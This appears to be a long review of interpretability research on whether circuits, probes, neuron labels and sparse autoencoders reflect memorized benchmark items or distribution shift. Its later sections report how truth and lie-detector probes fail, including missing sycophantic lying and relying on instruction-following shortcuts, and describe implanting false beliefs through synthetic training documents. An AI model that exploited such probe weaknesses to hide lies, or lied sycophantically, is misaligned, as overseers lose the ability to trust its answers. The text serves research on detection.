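Restoring all of an attention head's connections could hide a real difference between the circuits for exposed and unseen items. The two circuits may use the same heads but send the heads' outputs to different places. If the researcher restores all of those connections, the circuits become nearly identical, and each will appear to work on the other's data.

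### Copying and reciting

A test that finds no difference is useful only if it would have detected a real one. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. Each prompt began with a cue and six random tokens, then repeated one of the six. Under one cue, the model had to copy the token that followed the repeated token's first appearance. Under the other, it had to give the repeated token's partner from a fixed table memorized in training.

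Seven models learned both rules. Before looking for circuits, the team checked whether each model used different parts for the two rules by disabling either the attention heads or the MLP blocks in the last three of its four layers. In one model, disabling the heads cut copying accuracy from 100 percent to 0 but left recitation at 100 percent. Disabling the MLP blocks left copying at 99 percent but cut recitation to 20 percent. Six of the seven models showed a similarly clear separation.

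In those six, the circuit tests gave very different results from those for word frequency. Circuits for the same rule shared 79 percent of their connections and worked equally well on each other's prompts. Circuits for different rules shared only 21 percent, compared with about 14 percent expected from their sizes alone. When tested on the other rule's prompts, they chose correctly between the two rules' answers 57.7 percent of the time on average, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Connections specific to one rule did not improve performance on the other.

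This is the part of the study closest to memorization, because one of the mechanisms retrieves stored answers. It shows that running circuits on each other's data can separate recall from working with the prompt, but it used only models in which the separation was already obvious. In the seventh model, the memorized rule also depended on attention, and the team excluded that model. A large language model might resemble the excluded one. A leaked benchmark question also has no cue for whether to recall or calculate, and the model may do both at once.

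### What the frequency results can't show

How often a word appears in the training data doesn't show whether a model has seen a particular test item. The prompts were random sequences that the models had almost certainly never seen, however common the words were. The 75 circuits therefore come from unseen items, for which the models had no stored answer to retrieve. The results show that circuits can differ when the mechanism apparently doesn't. They don't show that memorized and unseen items share a mechanism, and the experiment with two rules shows that recall can use a different mechanism.

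Even for word frequency, the test could miss small effects. It had an 80 percent chance of detecting an advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 points, depending on the model. That estimate treats the comparisons as independent, although some share circuits. ACDC also keeps or removes each connection at all token positions at once, so the test could miss a difference between two conditions that used the same connection at different positions.

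The team repeated the main tests on subject-verb agreement. After a prompt such as "The curtains near the scaffold", the model should prefer "are" to "is", even though the nearer noun is singular. Between 94 and 99 percent of the gain from band-specific connections carried over to other bands, and the connections found in most conditions again recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy. Pythia-410M was the only model whose circuits had a statistically significant advantage on their own band (1.9 points). Rare-word circuits were no longer consistently larger, and the unequal transfer reversed in four of the five models, which supports the explanation based on size. The team didn't repeat the activation swaps or the comparison of connections with whole components.

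Two circuits can also have the same average accuracy but fail on different items. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 means none and 1 means perfect agreement. In Mahale's study, kappa between circuits was 0.015, so Mahale argues that the circuits are not interchangeable. However, a third of those circuits had just 10 connections, and circuits of the least accurate sizes were right only about half the time. Kappa stayed low for the larger, more accurate circuits too, but low agreement doesn't have to come from a difference in data. Bayat Makou and colleagues also found a kappa near zero for circuits from the same band, and between 0.15 and 0.27 for circuits from different bands.

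So the copying circuits are interchangeable in average accuracy, but not on individual items. This is a serious limit for contamination research, because a model memorizes particular items. A circuit could lose the stored answers to 10 percent of a benchmark with little change in its average score.

### A mechanism check that a memorizing model passes

Another approach is to define in advance what a proper mechanism should look like and check whether a model has it. Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tried this with two copies of a 33-million-parameter model trained to turn English requests into database queries. Each request used synonyms for the real table and column names, such as "url" for a column called "website". One model saw the database schema, which lists the real names, with every training example. The other never saw it, so it had to memorize which names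 usually go with which words.

The table gives percent accuracy on new requests.

| Schema in training | Schema in test | Whole query correct | Field names correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 72.1 | 93.5 |
| No | Yes | 10.4 | 83.6 |
| Yes | No | 0.0 | 40.4 |
| Yes | Yes | 94.0 | 99.1 |

A researcher who saw only the 93.5 percent might think that the model without a schema had learned the task properly. To look for a mechanism that reads the schema, Habibi and colleagues changed one word in it and applied three rules to each of 100 examples:

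- The change must shift the model's preference between the two words by more than a set amount.
- Restoring the original activation at that word, in a single layer, must recover at least 90 percent of the shift.
- The layer that most often works across examples must also work for this one.

The model trained with schemas passed all three on 76 examples. The model trained without them passed on 59.

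If the second model has no mechanism for reading a schema, the check gave a false pass 59 percent of the time. The model may instead respond to schema words in a simpler way, such as favoring any word that appears in the prompt. Either way, a pass is weak evidence that a model matches the request to the schema.

Part of the problem is that the rules are not independent. The original and altered prompts differ in only one word, and the team restored activations at that word, starting from the earliest layer. Restoring them this early almost turns the altered prompt back into the original. A model that passes the first rule will therefore nearly always pass the second, and it will usually pass the third, since the same early layer should work for most examples. The pass rate therefore mostly measures whether the model reacts to the changed word.

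Habibi and colleagues argue that their check separates the models better than accuracy does, because the models differ by 17 points on the check and by about 5 on accuracy. But the models differ by 22 points in whole queries correct, and adding or withholding the schema separates them even more sharply. Each of the five categories has 20 examples, and in two categories the models differ by a single example.

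The reported effect sizes are also inconsistent. The text reports that schema training increased the average shift in preference by 1.23, but the table of results gives 0.93. For one category, the text gives 2.35 and the table 0.77. The table's five categories do average 0.93, but the paper doesn't explain why the text differs, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

The study is direct evidence that a model can score well through memorized associations and still pass a mechanism check. But the test requests were new, so it didn't directly test memorized items.

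### Running each circuit on the other's data

The most useful test for exposed and unseen items is to run each circuit on the other's data. Let $A(C, X)$ be the accuracy of circuit $C$ on items $X$. The loss on unseen items is

$$L_{\text{unseen}} = A(C_{\text{unseen}}, \text{unseen}) - A(C_{\text{exposed}}, \text{unseen}).$$

Both terms use the same items, so item difficulty can't explain the loss. The researcher should also compute the loss between two circuits found on separate samples of unseen items, which shows how much of the loss comes from the circuit search. The test needs to keep only the selected connections, not whole components.

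Even when recall is a separate mechanism, transfer between exposed and unseen items may fail in only one direction. If a model can both recall and calculate the answers to exposed items, a calculation circuit will work on both exposed and unseen items, while a recall circuit will fail on unseen ones. Unequal circuit sizes can produce the same pattern, as they probably did in Pythia-1.4B and in part for the recitation circuits that Lasy and colleagues studied. A one-way failure is therefore evidence of memorization only if the circuits are about the same size.

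A circuit could transfer perfectly from exposed to unseen items without showing how the model answers either. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found 12 neurons in a small Qwen3 model that seemed important for questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27 percent on the original questions and 24 percent on ten new ones. But replacing their values with values from other capital questions changed almost nothing, so the neurons apparently held nothing specific to the question.

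## Does a probe find a concept, or words it has already seen?

Memorization can distort a probe's results in two ways. First, the probe learns from labeled examples and may memorize which label goes with each word. If "kettle" is a noun in all the probe's training sentences, the probe can label it correctly in new sentences just by recognizing the word, even if the model's activations contain no information about nouns. Second, the model's training data may have included the annotated dataset, so the activations may carry memorized labels. Researchers have measured memorization by the probe since at least 2019. They have studied the effect of the model's exposure much less, and the usual checks on the probe can't detect it.

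### Random labels

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to give each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags. For comparison, they created a *control task*, in which each word in the vocabulary gets a random tag that stays the same in every sentence. A probe can learn these tags only by identifying each word and memorizing its tag. *Selectivity* is the difference between the two accuracies:

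$$\text{selectivity} = A_{\text{real tags}} - A_{\text{random tags}}.$$

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three probes do equally well on the real tags, but the larger network can memorize so well that its 97.3 percent accuracy is weak evidence about what ELMo encodes. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, is a common way to restrain a probe, but it did not reliably help.

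Selectivity also changes which ELMo layer appears to represent parts of speech better. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2 against 96.6 percent), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words are easier to identify from the first layer, so a probe there can rely on them more. A probe on a version of ELMo with untrained layers above its word vectors reached 96.3 percent, so accuracy alone would suggest that the second layer had learned almost nothing about parts of speech.

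Researchers still use control tasks. The interpretability survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents them as a baseline for probes, and other researchers have adapted them to test for new shortcuts. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), the probes predict whether patching in an activation from a given point in a model's written reasoning will succeed. Patches from early points succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among activations from the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average of 0.28 AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen2.5-7B.

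The main objection to control tasks is that random labels measure how much a probe *can* memorize, which may differ from how much it does memorize when the real labels follow a pattern. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) adds that control tasks are unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task gives it only one tag, so the ideal probe for that task would simply memorize each word's tag.

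The score depends on the activations as well as the probe. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a method that was the most selective on other tests reached 74.5 percent on random tags, which made it look like the least selective. A probe can learn random tags better from some activations than from others, because some make words easier to identify. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how compactly the labels can be encoded given the activations, which penalizes a probe that has to learn word by word.

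### Comparing words from two halves of the data

A method from Charles University in Prague measures memorization with the real labels. *Measuring Memorization Effect in Word-Level Neural Networks Probing* (2020) describes the steps:

1. Split the annotated training sentences at random into two halves.
2. Train the probe on one half, the "seen" half.
3. Run the probe on a separate set of test sentences.
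4. Among the test words, pick out those that occur in the seen half but not in the unseen half, and those that occur in the unseen half but not in the seen half.
5. Compare the probe's accuracy on the two groups.

"Seen" and "unseen" refer to the probe's training data, not the model's. The random split makes the two groups comparable, whereas comparing test words that occur in the training sentences with those that don't would mostly compare common words with rare ones. With the split, a probe that relies only on what the activations encode about parts of speech should do equally well on both groups, and any advantage on seen words measures memorization.

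The Prague team tried this on a Czech-to-English translation model, repeating each experiment ten times with different splits. They compared word embeddings, which give each word the same vector in every sentence, with contextual representations, which also depend on the rest of the sentence. The table gives the gap in percentage points between seen and unseen words.

| Training sentences | Embeddings, linear probe | Embeddings, neural probe | Contextual, linear probe | Contextual, neural probe |
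|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 24.1 | 21.8 | 3.3 | 4.4 |
| 1,000 | 14.2 | 7.9 | 0.8 | 1.9 |
| 30,000 | 5.4 | 4.1 | 0.0 | 1.6 |

Trained on word embeddings from 50 sentences, the linear probe was right on 98.5 percent of seen words but 74.3 percent of unseen ones. With contextual representations, the gap never exceeded 5 points, and it disappeared when the linear probe had the most training data. The paper concludes that the stronger probe memorizes more. This holds for contextual representations, but with word embeddings the linear probe had the larger gap at every training size.

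The method can't test common words, because they nearly always occur in both halves. A word that appears in $k$ training sentences has a chance of about

$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^k$$

of landing entirely in one half. For a word in ten sentences, that is about 1 in 500. Prepositions and punctuation marks almost never qualify, ordinary nouns and verbs seldom do, and words missing from either the training or the test sentences drop out too. So a gap of zero shows that the probe isn't memorizing fairly rare words, and leaves open what it does with the common words that make up most of a text.

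The same limit affects comparisons down the columns. A fairly common word may appear only once in 50 sentences and so qualify, whereas only rare words can qualify in 30,000. Part of the fall from 24.1 to 5.4 points may come from this change in the words tested.

### Invented words

Another way to rule out memorized words is to test the probe on words that don't exist. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021) did this in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, using "Jabberwocky" sentences, named after Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem. They replaced many of the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in the test sentences of the English Web Treebank, a collection of web text annotated with grammatical structure, with invented words in the same grammatical form. "She repaired the kettles" might become "She plorded the glibs". The grammar stays the same, so a probe that relies only on grammar should do equally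 well.

They trained two probes on BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa's representations of normal sentences, then tested them on the Jabberwocky versions. One probe predicts which pairs of words have a direct grammatical link. Its accuracy fell by an average of 15.4 points across the three models. With BERT, it still beat a baseline that uses fixed word vectors and word positions by 20.4 points.

The other probe predicts how many links separate each pair of words, and is scored by how well its predictions correlate with the true distances. Its baseline ignores the words and predicts the typical structure for a sentence of that length. BERT's lead over this baseline shrank by 53 percent, from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's shrank by 77 percent, from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 scored 0.580, slightly below the 0.584 of an even simpler baseline that links each word to its neighbor.

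Hall Maudslay and Cotterell conclude that the probes rely partly on meaning. A probe could link "drank" to "tea" because the two go together, regardless of the rest of the sentence. This differs slightly from memorizing a label for each word, and the experiment can't distinguish the two. The experiment also introduces distribution shift, since the invented words were rare or absent in the models' training data, and the models may have processed the whole sentence less well as a result. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell note that the probes may be at fault, and that a fairer test would also train the probes on invented words, but they had too few such words to do this.

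### When the model has seen the annotations

Some public annotated datasets are in the training data of language models. *Prompting Language Models for Linguistic Structure* (2022) searched the Pile for the tag that marks words like "and" and "or" in a widely used annotation format. It found 1,325 labeled occurrences from the English Web Treebank, including 155 from the test sentences, but none from GUM, another English treebank. Models trained on the Pile, such as Pythia and GPT-Neo, were therefore exposed to labeled test data. The Jabberwocky results don't have this problem, because BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa are older than the Pile.

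Exposure may still have little effect. *Step-by-step Instructions and a Simple Tabular Output Format Improve the Dependency Parsing Accuracy of LLMs* (2025) fine-tuned newer models on the English Web Treebank with and without its test sentences. Including the test sentences raised accuracy by more than 0.7 points on parts of speech and more than 2.3 on grammatical links, and the paper takes this as a sign that the models had not been contaminated. The gains do show that the models had not memorized all the annotations, but a model that had seen the test sentences and memorized only some of their annotations would also have improved.

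Datasets of true and false statements could be more vulnerable, because a dataset file may put the label directly after the statement. If a model had memorized such a file, its activations at the statement's last token, where many truth probes read them, could encode the label that comes next. A researcher could then mistake the memorized label for a representation of truth.

The checks on the probe would not detect memorization by the model. Control tasks use invented labels, so a model that had memorized the real labels would raise the probe's accuracy only on the real task, which would increase selectivity. In the Prague method, the gap could be zero even if the model had seen the sentences in both halves.

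No published study appears to isolate this effect by comparing how well probes for a concept, such as truth or part of speech, work on exposed and unseen items from the same source. In the closest experiment, by Dai and colleagues, probes recovered the next token of a math solution more easily on exposed problems. This makes it plausible that exposure also inflates results from truth probes, but a token of a memorized solution is much more specific than truth. The probes in *Excess Separability* (2026) are built to detect exposure itself rather than a concept such as truth.

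Evidence from outside language is only suggestive, and it conflicts. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) compared ImageNet images that had near-copies in a model's training data with ImageNet images that did not. Accuracy was 14 points higher on the leaked images. But on Flickr30k, a model found the right caption for only 30 percent of leaked images, compared with 80 percent for the whole dataset. Leakage is unlikely to cause such a drop, so the leaked images probably differed in other ways.

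*Greater than the Sum of Its Parts* (2025) avoided that problem by retraining a protein model without the 131,440 of 423,885 training proteins that resembled test proteins. The retrained model scored about the same on the benchmarks. These results concern accuracy on images and proteins, so they apply to language probes only by analogy.

### Truth probes and familiar statements

A truth probe can't work unless the model has learned the facts. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025), Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues trained a one-layer model that first memorized individual facts and only later developed representations of true and false statements that a linear probe could separate. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) found that models represent a relation such as "capital of" more linearly when its subjects and objects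 appear together more often in the training data. A researcher who probes only well-known facts may therefore find a cleaner structure than the model has for obscure ones. This limits how far the result generalizes, though it isn't contamination.

Wording also affects how well probes perform. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) altered the text of four datasets, including MMLU and a set of simple true and false statements, to make it less like ordinary training text. They added typos or stray punctuation, put sentences into Yoda's word order, negated them, or translated them into French and Spanish. They then trained new probes on each altered version, so unlike in the Jabberwocky test, a drop in performance can't come from applying an old probe to unfamiliar text.

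On the simple statements, probes on Llama 3.1 8B started with an AUROC of at least 0.96, and scores fell as the text became harder for the model to predict. Haller and colleagues used perplexity to measure how unfamiliar the text was. For OLMo, whose training data is public, they checked perplexity against how often six-token sequences from the statements occur in that data. The correlation was −0.69, and using the counts instead of perplexity gave the same overall result. The decline was steepest in Llama 3.1 70B, the largest model, and nearly absent in Gemma 3 4B.

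Memorized benchmark items would produce this pattern, but so would ordinary difficulty in reading text full of typos. Some results count against memorization of the exact wording. Negating the simple statements did not lower the scores of probes trained on activations. Scores did not fall less on topics with more familiar wording, and in MMLU the decline was about as steep for questions the model answered correctly as for the full set. Translation lowered scores a lot without raising perplexity. Memorization of the English items could explain this, but Llama may also just know less in French. The study has no unseen items for comparison, so it can't show how much of the decline comes from exposure.

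Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, varied the familiarity of the statements instead of their wording. They relabeled some statements about unreal things as true and retrained truth probes on 21 models. Some of these statements came from well-known fiction, such as the location of Bikini Bottom, and others used invented names. They then measured the share of real facts that the probe no longer classed as true. The typical share was below 2 percent for city locations, 4 percent for medical uses and 8 percent for word definitions. The difference between familiar and invented statements was small and inconsistent.

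The models' answers were much less stable. Dies and colleagues put 100 of the statements about cities in the prompt as context. When the context used invented names, the models typically stopped accepting about half of the true statements they had accepted before, compared with 27 percent or less when it used fiction. Dies and colleagues inferred familiarity from the type of statement, and acknowledge that they could not fully separate familiarity from memorization and other factors.

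Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, controlled what the model saw. For each of 24 false claims, such as that cakes bake at 450°F, they separately trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 generated documents that supported the claim. Linear probes often scored the implanted claims much like true statements, although blatantly false ones, such as a changed law of gravity, remained distinguishable. Training on a false claim can therefore change how a truth probe scores it. However, the documents were varied articles and reports, and the model also used the claims in new tasks, so this was closer to learning a false fact than to memorizing a test item.

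### Old probes on new data

Truth probes often work on topics outside their training data, which they should not do if they had learned only the words in that data. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), probes trained on simple factual statements did better on MMLU questions than probes trained on MMLU itself. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found good transfer among five types of truth in Llama 3.3 70B. This is good evidence against memorization by the probe, but we can infer little from it about the model's exposure, since the model may have seen all the datasets.

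Transfer can also come from a shared format. *Rift* (2026) describes a lie probe for a small Qwen model that was trained on 12 geography facts and then perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history. The paper acknowledges that the probe may have learned the template of the lies, which was the same in every topic. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, neither the new probes nor earlier ones could detect sycophantic lying, where the model goes along with the user, but training on all the types together worked.

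von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, built new data to find out what earlier probes had learned. They asked three models about basic facts, once as a normal assistant and once in a role such as a flat-earther, and collected 8,916 responses. A probe can separate these answers just by detecting the role in the prompt, so they also placed both answers after the role-play prompt.

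Two further tests separated truth from properties that usually accompany it. In one, examples in the prompt made the false answer more likely than the true one. In the other, the false answer followed a formatting instruction and the true answer broke it. The table gives the AUROC for five of the probes on Llama 3.3 70B. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 0 means the probe ranks every false answer above every true one.

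| What the probe learned from | Original prompts | Same role-play prompt | False answer likelier | False answer compliant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in chat form | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.11 |
| Role-play with a reason to lie | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| Paired honest and dishonest chat replies | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.03 |
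| Statements plus forced wrong answers (new) | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Several earlier probes had learned to detect whether the model was following instructions. The new probe's training data removed that shortcut by including questions that the model was instructed to answer falsely. More varied training data can also help. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on about 153,000 transcripts from many settings, and the probes worked well in settings unlike those in the training data.

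The role-play questions were new but used existing facts, and von Klinski and colleagues kept only questions that the models could answer correctly. Their results therefore concern shortcuts the probe learned and don't compare facts the models had seen with facts they hadn't. The test that made false answers more likely comes closest to memorization, because a model also assigns high probability to text it has memorized. A probe that tracks likelihood might therefore classify a memorized falsehood as true. However, the test raised the probability of false answers by putting examples in the prompt, and memorized text could affect the probes differently.

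## Do explanations found on one dataset hold on another?

When an explanation found on an old benchmark doesn't fit a newer one, the main alternative to memorization as the cause is distribution shift, a difference in kind between the two datasets. Much more evidence supports distribution shift. For instance, circuits differ slightly depending on how common the words in a prompt are, even when the model has never seen any of the prompts.

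### One neuron, three meanings

A common way to find out what a neuron represents is to run the model on many sentences and read the ones that activate the neuron most. If they have something in common, the neuron presumably detects it. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) did this with four datasets instead of one, using about 625,000 sentences in total: questions from Quora, two sets of Wikipedia text, and sentences from online novels. For randomly chosen neurons in BERT's last layer, it compared the ten most activating sentences from each dataset.

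Neuron 221 seemed to have a clear meaning each time:

- On Quora, it responded to questions about what a song means, such as Eric Clapton's "Angel".
- On one of the Wikipedia sets, it responded to historical events in sentences that begin with a date, such as an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber on 15 September 1940.
- In the novels, it responded to characters taking out an object, such as a document from a briefcase or a business card from a pocket.

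A researcher with only one of these datasets would have had no reason to doubt the result. To find out how common the problem is, annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were highly activating or random. Two annotators agreed on a pattern in 80 percent of the sets for neurons, 82 percent of the sets for random directions (arbitrary combinations of neurons), and 14 percent of the sets of randomly chosen sentences.

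On average, a neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets. This average may be based on only a few neurons, because the 25 neurons counted in the results appear to be 25 sets of sentences divided among the datasets.

Bolukbasi and colleagues give several causes. Each dataset occupies its own region of BERT's activation space, so the most activating Quora questions and the most activating Wikipedia sentences come from different parts of that space. BERT also gives similar sentences similar activations. The top ten sentences therefore often share a topic, whether or not the neuron is related to it, which helps explain why random directions look meaningful too. People also find patterns easily, and some annotators reported nearly three times as many patterns per set as others.

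Some directions have a meaning only within one dataset. The team took 915 common tokens and divided each dataset's sentences into five groups, from lowest to highest activation of a given neuron. They then checked whether each token became steadily more or less frequent from group to group. Chance alone would produce such a trend for $2/5! \approx 1.7$ percent of neuron-token pairs. In any single dataset, 23 to 30 percent of pairs had a steady trend, but only 1.9 percent had one in all four datasets. That is still far more than chance would produce in four datasets at once, so BERT also has some directions that keep their meaning across datasets. Many of these involve very common words, such as "can" and "is".

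Neuron 221's apparent meaning changed between Wikipedia and the collection of novels. Exposure during training is a poor explanation for this change, because BERT's developers trained it on both sources.

### Labels for image neurons

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, found the same problem in a model that classifies scenes. They labeled 123 neurons using two image datasets with annotated objects, ADE20k and Pascal, and 60 neurons got very different labels. Neuron 239 was labeled a pool table detector using ADE20k and a horse detector using Pascal. One likely reason is that some objects appear much more often in one dataset than in the other. Dogs are in 12 percent of Pascal images but 0.5 percent of ADE20k images, and the Pascal explanation of the model's "corn field" predictions includes dogs.

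Ramaswamy and colleagues advise researchers to use data similar to the model's training data. This reduces distribution shift but can increase exposure, because the most similar data is the training data itself. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) write in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* that researchers often do evaluate explanations on the model's own training or validation data. They recommend evaluating an explanation on data that wasn't used to produce it. This is a sensible rule against overfitting, but a researcher could follow it and still use two halves of the same leaked benchmark.

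### Simplified models that diverge on new data

Researchers often explain a model by reducing its activations to a few dimensions or clusters and describing what those encode. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested whether a model behaves the same way when it runs on these reduced activations. They trained small two-layer transformers on sequences of nested brackets, such as ([]{}), with 20 types of bracket and nesting up to ten deep. To close a bracket correctly, the model has to find the most recent one that is still open.

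In the layer that does this, each position has a query vector, which the model compares with the key vectors of earlier positions to decide where to attend. The team simplified this step in three ways:

- **Fewer dimensions.** They replaced each query $q$ with $V_k V_k^\top q$, where the columns of $V_k$ are the $k$ directions that best capture the variation in the vectors, and did the same for keys.
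- **Clusters.** They replaced each query or key with the center of its cluster.
- **One-hot attention.** They put all the attention on the highest-scoring position.

They fitted the first two to 1,000 training sequences, while the third needs no data. A simplified model with only four dimensions made almost exactly the same predictions as the original on new sequences whose pattern of opening and closing had occurred in training. On new patterns, the original was still nearly always right, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. The original was right about 75 percent of the time when nesting was deeper than ten. An eight-dimensional version did poorly at depths 11 and 12 in cases the original handled well.

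Reducing dimensions and clustering therefore made the original model look less general than it was. But one-hot attention was slightly more accurate than the original on deeply nested sequences, so a researcher who treated it as a description of the model would have expected the model to generalize better than it did.

The team then trained larger models to predict the next character in Java functions and simplified one attention head at a time. The simplified models agreed with the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, but showed no clear gap on Java functions with deeper nesting. The gap between languages was largest for a head that helps copy words from earlier in a function. With this head simplified to 16 dimensions, the model completing such a word agreed with the original 75 percent of the time on Java and as little as 61 percent on another language. These figures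 cover only characters that the original model predicted correctly. The gap was generally smaller on its mistakes, so counting only correct predictions can exaggerate the effect of distribution shift.

Memorization of test items can't explain the bracket results, because none of the test sequences were in the training data. The results are relevant to memorization only by analogy, but they show that an explanation fitted to training data can miss the part of a mechanism that handles new cases.

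### What a guarantee of stability covers

Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked out when a neuron's label can be trusted. They treated labeling as machine learning in reverse, a search for a human concept that matches a neuron rather than for a model that matches human labels. Results about how well a trained model generalizes can then be adapted to neuron labels.

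Suppose a researcher scores each concept by the share of images on which the neuron and the concept agree. With $n$ images and $|C|$ candidate concepts, there is a probability of at least $1 - \delta$ that every measured score is within

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|C|/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the true score. With 1,000 concepts, 10,000 images and $\delta = 0.05$, $r$ is about 0.023. The concept with the highest measured score is then at most $2r$, or 4.6 points, worse than the best one available.

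The theorem assumes that the images are independent samples from one distribution and defines the true score on that distribution, so it gives no guarantee for a different kind of dataset. The method for measuring stability has the same limit. It creates 100 new datasets by sampling from the original with replacement, labels the neuron on each, and reports a set of labels that covers at least 95 of the 100 runs. This shows how much the label depends on which images were sampled. Neuron 221 could still get one label on every resample of Quora and another on every resample of Wikipedia.

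*Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) argues that explanations create an illusion of understanding when researchers check them only on the distribution that produced them. It calls for researchers to use an explanation to predict what the model will do after a controlled change in the data that preserves the proposed mechanism and breaks competing shortcuts. Changing the numbers in a MATH problem, as Schaeffer and colleagues did, is one such change. If the new numbers don't make the problem harder, a circuit that calculates the answer should still work, while one that retrieves a stored answer should not.

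### Dictionaries learned from a dataset

A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network trained to rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. It learns this dictionary from the model's activations on a chosen dataset, so the choice of data affects which features the dictionary contains as well as how a researcher later interprets them.

*SAEs are highly dataset dependent* compares two autoencoders for the same small Qwen chat model, one trained on web text from the Pile and the other on chatbot conversations. Both were used to reconstruct the model's refusal direction, which is the average difference between its activations on harmful and harmless instructions. The web-text autoencoder needed more than 32 features to do better than a single feature from the chat autoencoder. The choice of training data also mattered more than the choice of model, since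 an autoencoder trained on the base model's activations on chat data reconstructed the direction better than one trained on the chat model's activations on web text. The base model is the version before chat training.

The likely reason is that harmful instructions are rare in web text, so a feature that detects them is of little use in a dictionary of limited size. However, the experiment used only one autoencoder per dataset, and chance can greatly affect which features an autoencoder learns. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the random seed and found that two large dictionaries for Llama 3 8B shared just 30 percent of their features. Even autoencoders that reconstruct their inputs well can differ in this way. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that autoencoders perform well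 after training on little data, but need much more before separate runs learn the same features.

*SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching* provides the missing comparison for GPT-2 small. The table gives the percentage of features in one 12,288-feature dictionary that have a close match in the other.

| What differed | Matching features (%) |
|---|---|
| Random seed only | 55 |
| Pile or RedPajama | 29 |
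| OpenWebText or RedPajama | 24 |
| OpenWebText or TinyStories | 15 |
| Pile or TinyStories | 11 |
| RedPajama or TinyStories | 6 |

Changing the dataset had a much larger effect than changing the seed. TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories written by language models, gave the lowest matches. GPT-2 can't have seen TinyStories, which was released later, whereas OpenWebText re-creates GPT-2's training data. But children's stories also differ from web text in vocabulary and subject, so the low matches may have nothing to do with whether GPT-2 had seen the data.

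*FaithfulSAE* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) has the same problem. It attributes unstable features to training autoencoders on data outside the model's distribution. On Pythia 2.8B, two autoencoders with different seeds shared 29 percent of their features when trained on text the model had generated, and 13 to 22 percent when trained on instruction datasets. On Pythia 1.4B, however, two of the three instruction datasets did as well as the generated text, and in five other models web text usually did slightly better than generated text. Cho and colleagues count data as outside the distribution if it was absent from the model's training or is too complex for the model. Because this definition covers both unseen text and text of a different kind, the results can't separate the effects of the two.

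Features from an existing dictionary also transfer unevenly. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (*Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, 2025) looked for features in Gemma 2 that indicate whether a question can be answered from the information given. They chose the features on SQuAD, a public set of questions about Wikipedia passages, where the best were right about 80 percent of the time. Several also worked well on newly generated equations, but the chosen features did badly on yes/no questions from BoolQ, another public dataset. An earlier layer had features that worked well on BoolQ, but they were not the ones chosen on SQuAD.

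Exposure during training doesn't explain this pattern well. BoolQ is more likely than the new equations to have been in Gemma's training data, yet the features transferred better to the equations.

### Exposed and unseen items from one source

Dai and colleagues compared randomly chosen exposed problems with held-out ones. Adding items from a different source to this comparison can separate the effect of exposure from the effect of a change in the kind of data. Suppose a circuit has a faithfulness of 0.90 on exposed items. If it scores 0.88 on unseen items from the same source and 0.60 on another dataset, the drop comes from the change in the kind of data. If it scores 0.62 on the unseen items and 0.60 on the other dataset, exposure is the more likely cause.

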